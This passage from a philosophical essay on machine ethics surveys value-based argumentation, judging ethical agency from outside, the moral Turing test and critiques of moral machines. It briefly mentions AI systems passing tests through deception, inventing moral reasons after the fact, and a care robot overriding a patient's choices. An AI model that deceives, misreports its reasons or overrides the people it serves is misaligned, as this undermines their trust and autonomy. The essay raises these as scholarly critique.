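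Bench-Capon and Modgil give a simpler argument for values, one that does not depend on Wittgenstein, in *Rules are Made to be Broken*. They describe a park where bollards enforce a rule against vehicles. Someone has a heart attack there, and the bollards stop the ambulance. The rule was meant to keep park users safe, but enforcing it now endangers one of them. Knowing that the rule is there for safety would give an agent a reason to break it, which knowing the rule alone would not. They conclude that a moral agent must be able to violate its norms and to work out when it should.

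One great advantage of rules is that designers who remove every forbidden action from a system can prove that it will never reach the states they want to avoid, provided their model covers every situation. In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) therefore recommends rules for small closed systems, such as electronic marketplaces that offer their users only legal moves. He thinks maximising utility suits larger but still well-defined problems, much as search suits chess. He considers values necessary when designers cannot foresee the situations an agent will meet and the agent has to take in information and arguments from others. A care robot in someone's home is in that position.

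Values also help explain why well-informed people disagree. Atkinson and Wyner (2013) point out in *The Value of Values* that someone may accept all the facts behind a decision and still reject it because it does not support the values she holds. Annie and her robot might agree about the missed doses, the danger and her son's likely reaction, but disagree about whether to tell him because they rank her health and her privacy differently. If the robot listed only facts to explain its decision, she could not tell from its answer where they differed.

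### Attack and defeat

The formal method extends the *argumentation frameworks* of the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, which record only which arguments attack which. A set of arguments is defensible if no member attacks another and the set attacks every outside argument that attacks it. When two arguments attack each other, a person can defend either one, and Dung's framework gives no reason to prefer one.

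In 2003, Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, supplied a reason by adding values. He defines a *value-based argumentation framework* as

⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩

where

- AR is a finite set of arguments;
- attacks is a relation between arguments, and no argument attacks itself;
- V is a set of one or more values;
- val assigns to each argument the value that accepting it would promote or defend;
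- P is the set of possible *audiences*, each of which corresponds to an ordering of V.

An audience may be a judge, a listener or the agent itself. Attacking an argument is no longer enough to defeat it:

A defeats B for audience *a* if and only if A attacks B and it is not the case that val(B) >ₐ val(A).

An attack fails only when the audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher than the attacker's. If both arguments promote the same value, or the audience has not ranked the two values, the attack succeeds.

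An agent can find the arguments that an audience should accept in four steps:

1. Delete every attack that fails for that audience.
2. Accept every argument that no remaining argument attacks.
3. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks, and delete it together with its own attacks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no arguments are left to decide.

Bench-Capon proves that each audience has exactly one largest defensible set, and that this set is not empty, as long as the framework contains no circle of attacks in which every argument has the same value. If a circle contains several values, an argument with a lower-ranked value must attack one with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the circle. Finding the set is fast for a single audience. Checking whether an argument would convince every possible audience can take much longer, because *n* values have *n*! orderings,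 which is 120 for five values.

His main example is a case that legal philosophers had already debated. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident. He enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out and takes some of hers. One argument, based on life, is that Hal may take the insulin to save himself. A second, based on property, attacks the first on the ground that infringing Carla's property rights is wrong. A third, also based on property, attacks the second on the ground that Hal does not infringe her rights if he compensates her. A fourth, based on life, attacks the third on the ground that nobody should die for being too poor to pay.

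If an audience ranks life above property, the fourth argument defeats the demand for compensation. The objection about Carla's rights then stands, but it is too weak to defeat Hal's claim to the insulin. If an audience ranks property above life, the demand for compensation stands and defeats the objection. Both audiences therefore conclude that Hal may take the insulin, and they disagree only about whether he must pay. Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it and *subjectively acceptable* if only some do. This distinction helps an agent explain its decisions, because the agent can sometimes show a critic that her ranking would lead to the same decision.

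Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank first. Otherwise, an audience could dismiss evidence by saying that it preferred another value. For example, if Carla has plenty of insulin, the objection that Hal is endangering her life fails whatever the audience values.

### From a state diagram to arguments

In Hal's case, people supplied the arguments and attached the values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, explain how an agent can generate its own arguments from a state diagram. Each state is a list of what is true. Each transition between states stands for a *joint action*, made up of one action by every agent involved, so the same choice by the robot can lead to different states depending on what other people do. The designer then labels the transitions with a function

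δ : Q × Q × V → {+, −, =}

where Q is the set of states. For each pair of states and each value, the function indicates whether moving from the first state to the second promotes the value, demotes it or leaves it unchanged.

Every plus sign gives the agent an argument of a standard form: in circumstances R, perform action A, which will bring about new circumstances S, achieve goal G and promote value V. Every minus sign gives it an argument against the action. Atkinson and Bench-Capon also list seventeen *critical questions* that can be used to attack an argument, including whether the circumstances are as described, whether a different action would promote the same value, and whether other agents' actions might change the outcome.

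For Annie's robot, the diagram might start from a state in which she has missed three doses and her son does not know. If the robot tells him and he rings her doctor, the transition promotes her health and demotes her privacy. If it tells him and he presses her to leave her home, the transition demotes her privacy and autonomy and does nothing for her health. The robot can use these labels to construct an argument for telling him, two arguments against it, and an objection that he may not react as it hopes. It has to settle the factual question of how he would react before it applies any ranking of values.

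An objection that fails to defeat a decision may remain in the accepted set. Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate this with a government that wants to reduce road deaths, either by installing speed cameras, which intrude on privacy, or by educating drivers, which costs money. If the government treats its budget as fixed and ranks life above freedom, it installs the cameras. The privacy objection is still undefeated, so the government can acknowledge in its explanation that the policy sacrifices some privacy. Such an explanation would suit Annie, who may want the robot to admit that she lost something when it told her son, even if telling him was right.

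The labels also limit what the agent can consider. As Zurek, Wyner and Bench-Capon (2024) point out in a study of judges' disagreements, values help determine which arguments a person can construct, as well as which she accepts. If the designers of Annie's robot leave privacy out of the diagram, the robot won't consider it, however its values are ranked. Hooker and Kim's rule for reporting missed medicine had a similar gap.

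### The ant's choice in winter

Bench-Capon compares different kinds of ethical agent in a scenario based on Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper and the biblical parable of the Prodigal Son. In summer, each agent either works, which is unpleasant but builds up a stock of food, or plays, which is pleasant but leaves it with nothing to eat in winter. An agent that played has to ask a worker for food, and dies if the worker refuses. A worker has more food than it needs to survive, and can either give away the surplus or enjoy it at a feast. The worker gains nothing by hoarding the surplus, because it does not last through the following summer. The ant in the fable refuses to share and the grasshopper dies, whereas the father in the parable feeds his son.

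Bench-Capon discusses the winter choice in prose. The following calculation, constructed for illustration, applies his method to four of the considerations he raises.

| Argument | What the ant should do | Reason | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Refuse | It can feast on the surplus | Pleasure (P) |
| A2 | Give | The grasshopper will otherwise die | Life (L) |
| A3 | Refuse | The grasshopper's idleness deserves punishment | Justice (J) |
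| A4 | Give | The two had agreed to take turns at working and playing | Promise-keeping (T) |

A1 and A2 attack each other, as do A2 and A3. A4 attacks A3, but A3 does not attack A4, because a grasshopper that was taking its agreed turn to play has done nothing to deserve punishment.

| Arguments in play | Ordering | Attacks that succeed | Accepted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | L > J > P | A2 on A1; A2 on A3 | A2 | Give |
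| A1, A2, A3 | J > L > P | A2 on A1; A3 on A2 | A1, A3 | Refuse |
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | T > J > L > P | A2 on A1; A3 on A2; A4 on A3 | A2, A4 | Give |

With life ranked first, A2 defeats both arguments for refusing, and neither can defeat A2. The ant could explain, "I gave her food because she would have died without it. Her life mattered more than punishing her for a summer of play, and more than my feast."

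With justice ranked first, no argument defeats A3, so the ant accepts it and rejects A2. Since A2 was the only argument that defeated A1, the ant can now accept A1 as well. The explanation is harsher: "I refused because she chose to play when she should have worked, and punishing that mattered more than saving her life. Once I had decided not to give the food away, I had no reason not to feast on it."

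In the third case, the ant still ranks justice above life. But A4 defeats A3, the only argument that defeated A2, so the ant accepts A2 again and rejects A1. It could say, "I gave her food because we had agreed that she would play this year and I would play next year. Keeping that promise mattered more than punishing idleness. With punishment ruled out, no value I rank above her life counted against saving it." The decision changes because the ant has a new consideration, even though it ranks the original three values as before.

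These results depend on how the designer defines the attacks. If the ant ranked justice above promise-keeping, the attack of A4 on A3 would fail, and the accepted set would contain arguments for both giving and refusing. This is odd, because someone who cares most about justice should not want to punish a grasshopper that kept to an agreement. The designer can avoid this result by adding "she had the ant's consent to play" as a separate factual argument against A3. Facts rank above all values, so A3 would then fail under every ordering, and even an ant that put justice first would give the grasshopper the food, provided that it ranked her life above its own pleasure.

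People can also infer from a decision the ranking of values that would explain it. Bex, Atkinson and Bench-Capon do this for both tales in *Arguments as a new perspective on character motive in stories*. They conclude that an ant that refuses must rank justice, or its own wealth, above the grasshopper's life. The father in the parable ranks his son's life above justice and wealth, and his elder son defends the opposite order. They read the parable as an attempt to persuade its audience to adopt the father's ranking, which is more general than a rule about feeding sons.

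### Virtues as preferences between needs

A ranking of values may reflect only taste. Achilles preferred a short life with glory to a long one in obscurity, and Bench-Capon sees nothing immoral in that choice. For a firmer basis, he turns from values to needs, using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy. It has five levels, from most basic to least: physiological needs such as food, safety, love and belonging, esteem, and self-actualisation, or realising one's potential. People should satisfy the more basic needs first. The grasshopper's need for food is at level 1. A communal feast serves level 3 needs, and playing alone serves a need at level 5, or at best level 4.

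Bench-Capon then defines three traits by how an agent ranks its own needs against those of others:

- An agent is *selfish* if it prefers its own less basic need to someone else's more basic need.
- It is *altruistic* if it prefers someone else's more basic need to its own less basic need.
- It is *sacrificial* if it prefers someone else's less basic need to its own more basic need.

An ethical agent must be altruistic and must not be selfish. Sacrifice goes beyond what morality requires. When two needs are at the same level, an agent may normally put itself first, although a mother will often go hungry so that her children can eat. The definitions build on *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, in which Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish what someone ought to do out of prudence from what she ought to do morally.

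By these definitions, an ant that lets the grasshopper starve just to enjoy a feast is selfish. A designer could discover this before the agent acts by checking whether its ordering puts the ant's pleasure above another's life. The grasshopper's summer of play is irresponsible if she does not think about winter, imprudent if she thinks about it and takes the risk, and selfish if she expects the ant to give up its feast for her. It is none of these if the two have agreed to take turns.

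Other virtues concern how an agent responds to wrongdoing. A just agent punishes it, a tolerant agent delays the punishment, and a merciful agent does not punish it at all. Bench-Capon thinks reasonable agents could prefer either justice or a limited tolerance. He is warier of mercy, because simulations have shown that norms collapse when nobody punishes those who break them.

Under Maslow's hierarchy, it is clearly wrong to rank one's own pleasure above another's life, but the hierarchy does not settle whether justice should rank above life. That ranking determined the result in the first two calculations. Maslow's second level includes order and law. If justice belongs there, an ant that refuses on grounds of justice puts a level 2 need above the grasshopper's level 1 need. This is close to the definition of selfishness, yet Bench-Capon regards the refusal as hard but fair. He defends it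 by appealing to what would happen to the community if idleness went unpunished, rather than to the hierarchy.

The scheme fits Annie's case even less well. It compares an agent's own needs with someone else's, but software has no needs. Bench-Capon acknowledges this and wants agents to respect human needs instead. Here, Annie's need for health conflicts with her own need for independence. A robot that always served the more basic need would override her whenever her health was at risk. That would be paternalistic rather than selfish, and none of the three definitions covers paternalism.

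### Three defences when things go wrong

Bench-Capon holds that an ethical agent should be able to explain its reasoning, and to offer some kind of excuse when its decision turns out badly. This goes beyond his basic definition, which requires only that the agent behave in a way that people would consider ethical in a human. He compares the defences that three kinds of agent could offer if each refused the grasshopper food and learned after her death that she had been too ill to work.

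The rule follower can say that it obeyed a rule against feeding those who did not work. This is true, but it does not settle whether the rule should have applied to someone who was ill. Bench-Capon compares this defence to those of people who legally avoid tax and of a driver who hits a pedestrian rather than swerve onto the wrong side of the road. If the designers enforced the rule by deleting the option of giving food, the agent cannot offer even this explanation, because it has no record of the rule.

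The utility maximiser would have to cite its model of the situation, the function it used to score outcomes, and its method of searching through them. Other people could check the model for omissions and judge whether the scoring was ethically acceptable. They would find the search harder to assess. An agent cannot examine every possible future, so it ignores some based on what it expects others to do. Bench-Capon thinks the agent's defence of its search would raise the most interesting questions.

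The value-based agent can say, "I believed that she had played by choice, and I rank punishing that above saving her life." A critic can dispute the belief and the ranking separately. Bench-Capon argues that people commonly use such terms to make excuses and to judge them, so this defence is easier to understand and evaluate than "I obeyed my rules" or "I maximised my expected utility", which in his view explain what the agent did without excusing it. The value-based agent also keeps the arguments it accepted and rejected, so anyone can inspect them, whereas one objectionable preference could easily go unnoticed in a complicated scoring function.

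### Is the value-based excuse the most understandable?

Bench-Capon argues for this claim but does not test it on people. Kasenberg and colleagues' experiment complicates it, because their robot followed rules and its full answers still did well. A rule follower can therefore give a much better explanation than "I obeyed my rules." Baum and colleagues' hospital robot adds up numerical strengths, as a utility maximiser might, and can still cite the reasons behind its choice. Bench-Capon notes that designers can add an explanation facility to a rule-following agent, although this would not be part of how the agent decides. His comparison is partly between one agent that keeps good records and two that do not.

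Many of the explanations a value-based agent gives are justifications rather than excuses. "Her life mattered more than my feast" defends the decision and admits no fault. The agent has an excuse when its values were acceptable but its information was wrong. In Bench-Capon's example, the grasshopper threatens the ant with a gun. If the ant thinks she is bluffing and refuses her, it may be foolish, but it has not acted unethically.

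The value-based method suits this kind of excuse because it separates facts from values. If Annie had been taking tablets from a spare box, the robot could correct its false belief about the missed doses and repeat the calculation with the same ranking. It would then have no health reason to tell her son, and could show her that it would have kept her secret had it known the facts. A rule-following robot could give a similar excuse, since its three-dose rule would not have applied either. The value-based agent has a clearer advantage when a rule does apply but leads to a bad result, as with the bollards in the park, because it can identify what the rule was meant to protect.

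However, the accepted arguments may not reveal the agent's motives. In the second calculation, the ant accepted both A1 and A3, so it could truthfully cite justice and say nothing about the feast. Bex and colleagues remark that the ant would be more likely to give justice as its reason, even if others suspected that it really cared about its wealth. Another ant, with the ordering J > P > L, would accept the same two arguments, refuse the same request and be able to give the same explanation. But if A3 is removed, an ant with the ordering J > L > P gives the food, while an ant with the ordering J > P > L still refuses, letting the grasshopper die for the sake of a feast. To tell these ants apart, a critic needs to know the complete ordering or ask what each would have done if justice had not been at stake. A value-based agent has the advantage of being able to answer that question precisely.

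Value-based explanations are also easy to follow partly because they leave out quantities. In the basic framework, a transition either demotes health or does not, whether Annie misses one tablet or ten. Bench-Capon and Modgil leave how much an action promotes or demotes a value for future work. Each argument also has only one value, so several lesser reasons do not automatically outweigh a greater one together. When several arguments support the same action, Bex and colleagues suggest ignoring the values that both sides share and following the highest-ranked value that remains. Baum and colleagues' robot considers how likely an emergency is, but a simple ranking of life above battery charge gives the same answer however small the chance. If the danger to Annie were one in a million, "health outranks privacy" would still be easy to understand but would be a poor reason for telling her son.

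An agent may also need to defend its ranking of values. Atkinson and Wyner describe an extension, proposed by Sanjay Modgil, in which arguments can attack attacks, so that an agent can give reasons for preferring one value to another. With that extension, the ant could argue that justice must come first because nobody would work if idleness went unpunished, and the grasshopper could dispute this. In the original framework, the ant can tell the grasshopper that it ranks justice above her life, but it cannot give a reason for that ranking.

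## Two views against the requirement: good behaviour is enough, and machines cannot give moral reasons

Langley, Hooker and Bench-Capon disagree about what an ethical agent's explanations should contain, but they all want it to be able to explain itself. Two groups of critics reject this requirement. Some hold that only conduct matters, so a machine that reliably does the right thing needs no reasons of its own. They would be content if Annie's robot acted well and said nothing. Others hold that moral reasons count only when a person gives them, so a machine can produce the words of a justification without justifying anything. These critics might worry more about a robot that explained itself well than about a silent one.

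### Good behaviour without ethical reasoning

Bench-Capon gives the conduct view a working definition, which requires only that an agent behave as an ethical human would. He adapts this from Marvin Minsky's definition of artificial intelligence as activity that people would call intelligent if a human had produced it. The designer chooses an ethical theory and does the ethical reasoning, and the agent only has to behave accordingly. A rule-following agent of this kind does not work out its rules or obey them out of respect for the moral law, both of which Kant would have required.

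Bench-Capon has practical reasons for setting the standard so low. A low standard lets designers avoid disputes about mental states and motives, and about whether people could accept an ethics that a machine had developed for itself, given how much its needs and way of life would differ from human ones. He also thinks society needs ethical agents now, when engineers can build machines that behave well but are perhaps far from building machines that reason well about ethics. He still wants agents to offer explanations and excuses where they can.

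The philosopher Anthony Beavers goes further. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* reports that he counts as a moral agent anything that "does the right thing morally, however determined", and that he treats *responsible* moral agents as a separate category. Separating agency from responsibility is typical of what *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* calls the functionalist approach, which focuses on whether robots can fulfil the functions of a moral agent. The traditional approach focuses instead on the features that philosophers have usually required, such as consciousness.

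The simplest way to build an agent that only behaves well is to remove its opportunities to behave badly. The designer starts with the kind of state diagram that value-based agents use, then enforces prohibitions by deleting the transitions for forbidden actions, and obligations by deleting every transition except the required one. In the story of the ant and the grasshopper, deleting "play" in summer and "give food" in winter produces agents that work every year and never reward idleness.

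Such an agent has no record of a rule to cite, because the rule existed only in the designer's mind and the agent has only a shorter list of options. Bench-Capon remarks that the agent is not even aware that a violation is possible.

*Electronic institutions*, such as the regulated marketplaces for which Bench-Capon recommends rules, work in this way. A famous early one was based on the Barcelona fish market. Any agent may join, but participants don't need to justify their actions, because they cannot misbehave.

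Annie's robot could have the same design. Its makers could remove the option of telling her son whenever she has asked for silence. The robot would then always keep her secret, even if she collapsed one night and he was the only person who answered the telephone. Removing options is also less useful than it seems when other agents can still misbehave. Bench-Capon notes that a rule-abiding agent must then recognise their violations, both to punish them and to get out of the bad situations they create. It needs some representation of the norms to do this, even if its own conduct never depends on one.

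On the conduct view, an ethical agent does not have to explain its judgements or respond to other people's explanations. Designers may add either ability if it is useful. The agent's behaviour must suit its context, but the designer can achieve much of this by describing the possible states in enough detail. Classification by values is acceptable as a design method, and in Bench-Capon's own value-based agents the designer ranks the values.

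### Judging ethical agency from outside

A machine that cannot do wrong seems different from one that could and usually does not. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, try to capture this difference without opening the machine up. They object that Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit agents depends on a machine's internal logic, which observers of a complex system often cannot inspect. By "ethical" they mean meeting a concrete set of human expectations, and not applying a philosophical theory. They call a machine explicitly ethical in a given situation if it meets two conditions:

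- *Condition I.* Observers have identified which of the available actions are ethical, using a theory that partly predicts the machine's behaviour and predicts it better than any other known theory.
- *Condition II.* Observers cannot guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those actions.

Their example is a robotic floor cleaner in a house with stairs and a toddler. Suppose the manufacturer cannot promise that the robot will never push the child down the stairs. If the robot has no ability to take such things into account, the manufacturer should label it accordingly and parents should supervise it. If it pushes the child, it has done what its program made it do, and any blame belongs to people.

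Suppose a better robot responds to its surroundings so that the best theory of its behaviour classes pushing toddlers as something it avoids. A home is still too unpredictable to guarantee that it will never push one. This robot meets both conditions. If it does push the child, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues say that it has done something wrong unless it has a good excuse. If engineers could prove that it would never push a child, it would fail Condition II and be only implicitly ethical. A learning system whose behaviour fits no ethical theory would fail Condition I.

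They also give a formal version. Let *A* be the set of actions open to the machine. *G*β contains the actions that are permitted according to people's expectations, and *G*α contains those that are permitted from the machine's perspective. *C* contains the actions that would show the machine to be defective, and no action in *G*β belongs to *C*. *x* ∼β *y* means that *x* and *y* are ethically equivalent according to people's expectations, and *x* ∼α *y* means that they are equivalent from the machine's perspective.

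| | Implicitly ethical | Explicitly ethical |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | *x* ∼β *y* for all *x*, *y* in *G*α | If *x* is in *G*α and *x* ∼β *y*, then *y* is in *G*α |
| (b) | *A* \ *G*α = *C* | If *x* is in *G*β and *x* ∼α *y*, then *y* is in *G*β |
| (c) | *G*α ⊆ *G*β | (*A* \ *G*β) \ *C* ≠ ∅ |

For an explicit agent, (a) and (b) mean that the machine groups actions along the same moral lines as people. Condition (c) means that it can do something wrong without malfunctioning. No machine can satisfy both definitions, because in an implicit agent every action outside *G*β is also outside *G*α and therefore in *C*. Every wrong action is then a malfunction, so the explicit agent's condition (c) fails.

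The distinction has legal consequences. A toaster that electrocutes someone has malfunctioned, and the law on defective products covers it. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think that explicit agents would need something closer to a standard of due care, because their makers cannot promise that certain things will never happen, only that the machine will always take certain considerations into account. Checking that promise would probably require some account of the machine's reasons.

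Yet Dyrkolbotn and colleagues do not trust the reasons a machine gives. Different ethical theories often recommend the same action, as they might in Annie's case, so a machine can cite a respectable theory that had nothing to do with its choice. They argue that a machine with a good enough "rationalisation engine" could find moral reasons for nearly everything it does. This is a serious objection to reasons that a separate component makes up afterwards, but it is weaker against Kasenberg and colleagues' shopping robot, which answers questions by consulting the same rules it acts on.

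The same difficulty affects judgements based on behaviour. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues admit that any finite set of observations fits any number of ethical theories, so they claim only to identify behaviour *consistent* with explicit ethical agency. Condition II is also odd, because it makes a machine's status depend on what observers know. If engineers proved that the better floor cleaner would never harm a child, it would stop being an explicit ethical agent, although nothing in it had changed. Hooker's account of agency avoids this result, because even a completely predictable robot can satisfy it.

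Dyrkolbotn and colleagues reject explanation as evidence of ethical agency, but they insist that a machine be sensitive to context. They think the most important norms are too vague to apply without judgement, and that people will expect a self-driving car to break a traffic rule when doing so greatly reduces the risk of a serious accident. Their definitions also require the machine to sort actions by ethical status, but not to label them with values.

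### The moral Turing test

In 2000 the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a *moral Turing test*. In Alan Turing's original test, judges try to tell a computer's answers from a person's. In the moral version, the conversation is about morality, and on some definitions a machine is morally intelligent if the judges cannot tell it from a human. But a machine could fail by giving noticeably better answers than people do, so Allen, Varner and Zinser suggested a *comparative* test, in which judges decide which set of answers is more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

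The test belongs with the conduct view because it does not examine what goes on inside the machine. But if judges see only what a machine says about morality, the test measures one narrow kind of conduct. An electronic institution that never permits a dishonest bid could not take part, because it cannot discuss morality.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that passing such a test is not enough to evaluate an autonomous system's behaviour. The test relies on imitation, so a system could pass it through deception or despite poor reasoning. They prefer *verification*, which requires designers to make the system transparent and have it represent its decisions explicitly in terms of norms, so that people can check the design itself. This standard would exclude a system that talks persuasively but whose workings are unknown, as well as one whose designer had deleted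 the forbidden options and left no norms to inspect.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried modified forms of both tests on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model now several generations old. They used short explanations of why ten acts were or were not wrong. Five were moral transgressions, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five merely broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The human explanations came from 68 students on an introductory philosophy course, and the researchers used the best one for each act. For GPT-4, they always used the first answer, with a limit of 600 characters.

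In the first stage, the 286 US adults in the final sample compared each pair of explanations on ten qualities, without knowing that a computer had written one of them. Scores on each quality ran from −10, if a participant preferred GPT-4's explanation in all ten pairs, to +10, if they preferred the students' explanation in all ten.

| Quality | Median score |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | −3 |
| More rational; participant agrees with it more | −2 |
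| More trustworthy, virtuous and fair; written by a better person | −1 |
| Compassion, emotion and bias | 0 (no significant difference) |

GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test, with an overall median of −1.4 (p < .001). The preference was reliable but mostly slight, since a score of −1 means that GPT-4 won one more pair than the students.

In the second stage, the researchers told participants that a chatbot had written one explanation in each pair and asked them to identify it. About 80% were right more than half the time. For individual acts, the proportion who answered correctly ranged from 58% to 82%. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, and Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised its answers by their quality. Style is a simpler explanation, since GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. 70% of participants said that the two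 sources differed in length, and the same proportion mentioned word choice.

These results show that ordinary readers thought a 2023 language model explained moral judgements at least as well as good undergraduates did. But the judgements were easy. Condemning an armed robbery does not require weighing competing values, whereas Annie's robot has to choose between her health and her privacy. GPT-4 was also commenting on other people's acts rather than explaining a decision of its own. Participants could not question it, so the study did not test whether it could respond to an objection.

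*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites evidence that emotional expressions, personalised opinions and displays of confidence make a language model seem more human-like, particularly when it gives moral advice. Judges in a moral Turing test may be responding partly to these cues.

Philosophers still disagree about the test. Bohn defends it in *The Moral Turing Test*, and he defended it again in 2025 after Diane Proudfoot compared it with Turing's original. In *The Moral Turing Test within the Frameworks for Normalizing Attitudes towards AI*, Antipov (2025) lists imitation and an "absence of understanding" among the test's problems.

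### Sparrow on moral authority

The philosopher Robert Sparrow would not consider a machine moral just because it passed the test. His argument in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021) rests on the nature of ethics, not on the present limits of AI, and draws largely on the work of the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita.

Sparrow imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma after a car crash. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam does not know what to do, and a friend recommends an app that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of ethicists would give. Adam follows its suggestion and sleeps well, confident that he did the right thing.

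Sparrow expects most readers to find this shallow, but not to think less of Brian, who uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, or of Charles, who lets a mechanic diagnose his car. If their advisers are wrong, Brian and Charles can say that they acted sensibly on what they knew. Adam cannot excuse himself this way. If he comes to regret what happened to his father, his remorse will be about his own decision, not the app's.

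According to Sparrow, a mathematical problem is the same for everyone, so any competent person can solve it for someone else, whereas a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person. Adam's character and history may be part of what the dilemma is, and nobody else can make the decision for him. Sparrow does not conclude that ethics is a matter of opinion, since Adam cannot make his choice right by approving of it. Sparrow's view is almost the reverse of Hooker's, which is that reasons must hold for anyone to whom they apply, whether person or machine.

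People ask one another for moral advice, and Sparrow thinks the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice. Sparrow observes that a sentiment can be profound when a moral exemplar expresses it and banal when it is printed on a tea towel. Two people may say the same thing, and only one will have "something to say". That person speaks seriously, stands behind her words, knows that others may hold her responsible for them, and has lived in a way that shows she understands what is at stake.

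A machine has no life of this kind, and no face or body with which to show that it is serious, so nobody could tell a wise machine from a foolish one. Sparrow infers that neither word applies to machines, which can at most advise people as a book does. He also rejects training a machine on ethicists' judgements, because the worth of moral advice depends on who gives it and to whom, and a collection of statements leaves this out.

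His last step concerns remorse. A machine could face a moral decision of its own only if it made sense to say that guilt had blighted its life or that forgiveness had transformed it. Sparrow struggles to imagine this, and suspects that if it ever happened, people would no longer be sure the thing was a machine. He had earlier suggested a similarly demanding test of moral *standing*, meaning whether a being's own interests count. According to *The Turing triage test*, a machine has a standing comparable to a human's if it can replace one of two people whose lives are at stake in a triage decision without changing the character of the dilemma.

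Suppose a nurse told Annie's son about the missed tablets and then said to Annie, "A threat to your life outweighs a confidence." Annie could hold her to that judgement, and the nurse might worry about whether she had been right. The robot can say the same sentence, but it has nothing to lose by being wrong, so Sparrow would say that its justification is one in form only.

Participants in Aharoni and colleagues' study found GPT-4's moral explanations more virtuous and trustworthy than the students', but this may not count against Sparrow. Only seven participants guessed that any of the explanations came from a machine, and 153 thought that undergraduates had written them, so they may have been crediting the virtue to an imagined person. The researchers did not ask for new ratings after revealing the source, so nobody knows whether participants would have kept their good opinion. They do cite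 research suggesting that a language model's advice influences people's moral judgements about as much when they know its source as when they think it comes from a human adviser. Sparrow could answer that advice can influence people without having authority.

A greater difficulty is that Annie may not need the speaker to have any authority. She can find out whether stopping her medicine is dangerous, and judge whether the danger outweighs her request, without knowing anything about the life of whoever raised the point. Sparrow accepts that some advice, such as an explanation of how to weigh expected consequences, is valuable whoever gives it, although he finds that it often fails to move people. His argument is therefore more persuasive against machines as moral advisers than against machines that give checkable reasons for their actions. The demand for an expressive face and body also seems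 too strong, because people learn a good deal about morality from authors they have never seen, though those authors had lives of their own.

A defender of the conduct view might say that anything that acts like a moral agent in every respect is one. *Moral zombies* replies that engineers may never manage to build a full functional equivalent of a human moral agent. According to other replies, even a perfect equivalent would not be a moral agent. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues, from virtue ethics, that behaviour shows what an agent did but may reveal nothing about why. On that account, acting for the right reasons requires experiencing a situation and the reasons it presents, which artificial agents do not do.

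Sparrow's argument rules out two of the four capacities for machines, since it implies that they cannot justify their judgements or really respond to anyone else's justification. If Annie's robot changed its plan when she mentioned her dizziness, it would have processed new information, but what she said would have had no moral force for it. Sparrow could accept the other two capacities as ways to help the people who decide. A robot might gather the facts about Annie's medicine, or list the values that each option would promote, and a nurse could use this as she would a reference book. The moral decisions would still belong to the robot's designers and users. Where the stakes are high, Sparrow thinks this may be a strong reason not to use AI at all.

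### Safe machines or moral machines

Other critics leave open whether machines can reason about morality and ask why anyone should want them to. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine the reasons machine ethicists usually give, including that such machines are inevitable, will prevent harm and will earn public trust, and find them all inadequate.

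Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that if machine ethicists want to prevent harm, they want *safe* machines and should call them that. The word "moral" encourages users to think a robot cares about them. Lifts, lawnmowers and ovens can all hurt people, and engineers deal with the danger by adding sensors, guards and warning lights, without giving the machines moral reasoning. A machine also does not need moral reasoning merely because it works where lives are at stake. A therapy dog in a care home needs good training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, passes its findings to a human operator, who decides what to do.

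Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are equally doubtful about trusting machines, because people feel betrayed when someone they trust lets them down but only disappointed when a machine they rely on fails. If the public is to trust anything, they want it to be the people responsible, who should earn that trust by opening algorithms to scrutiny, adopting codes of conduct and certifying how they develop robots. This places the duty to explain on the makers. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while academic research continues. The safe robot they would allow closely resembles Bench-Capon's minimal ethical agent, though they would not call it ethical.

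Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, agree that a toaster only has to be safe. They identify three kinds of situation in which safety is not enough:

1. The machine could allow harm by doing nothing, as when someone falls into a river.
2. It must weigh one person's safety against another's, as a triage robot would if medicine were scarce.
3. Safety conflicts with another value. A robot that cared only about safety would try to make sure that a patient always took her medicine, even if she had chosen not to.

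They argue that in such cases a machine may need to make moral judgements itself if handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from several machine ethicists. Fabio Fossa describes a patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating. A robot that keeps feeding her without injuring her is perfectly safe, but it may be doing her a serious wrong. Susan and Michael Anderson give the opposite case, of a robot that rightly pushes a child over, hurting him a little, to keep him out of the path of a speeding car.

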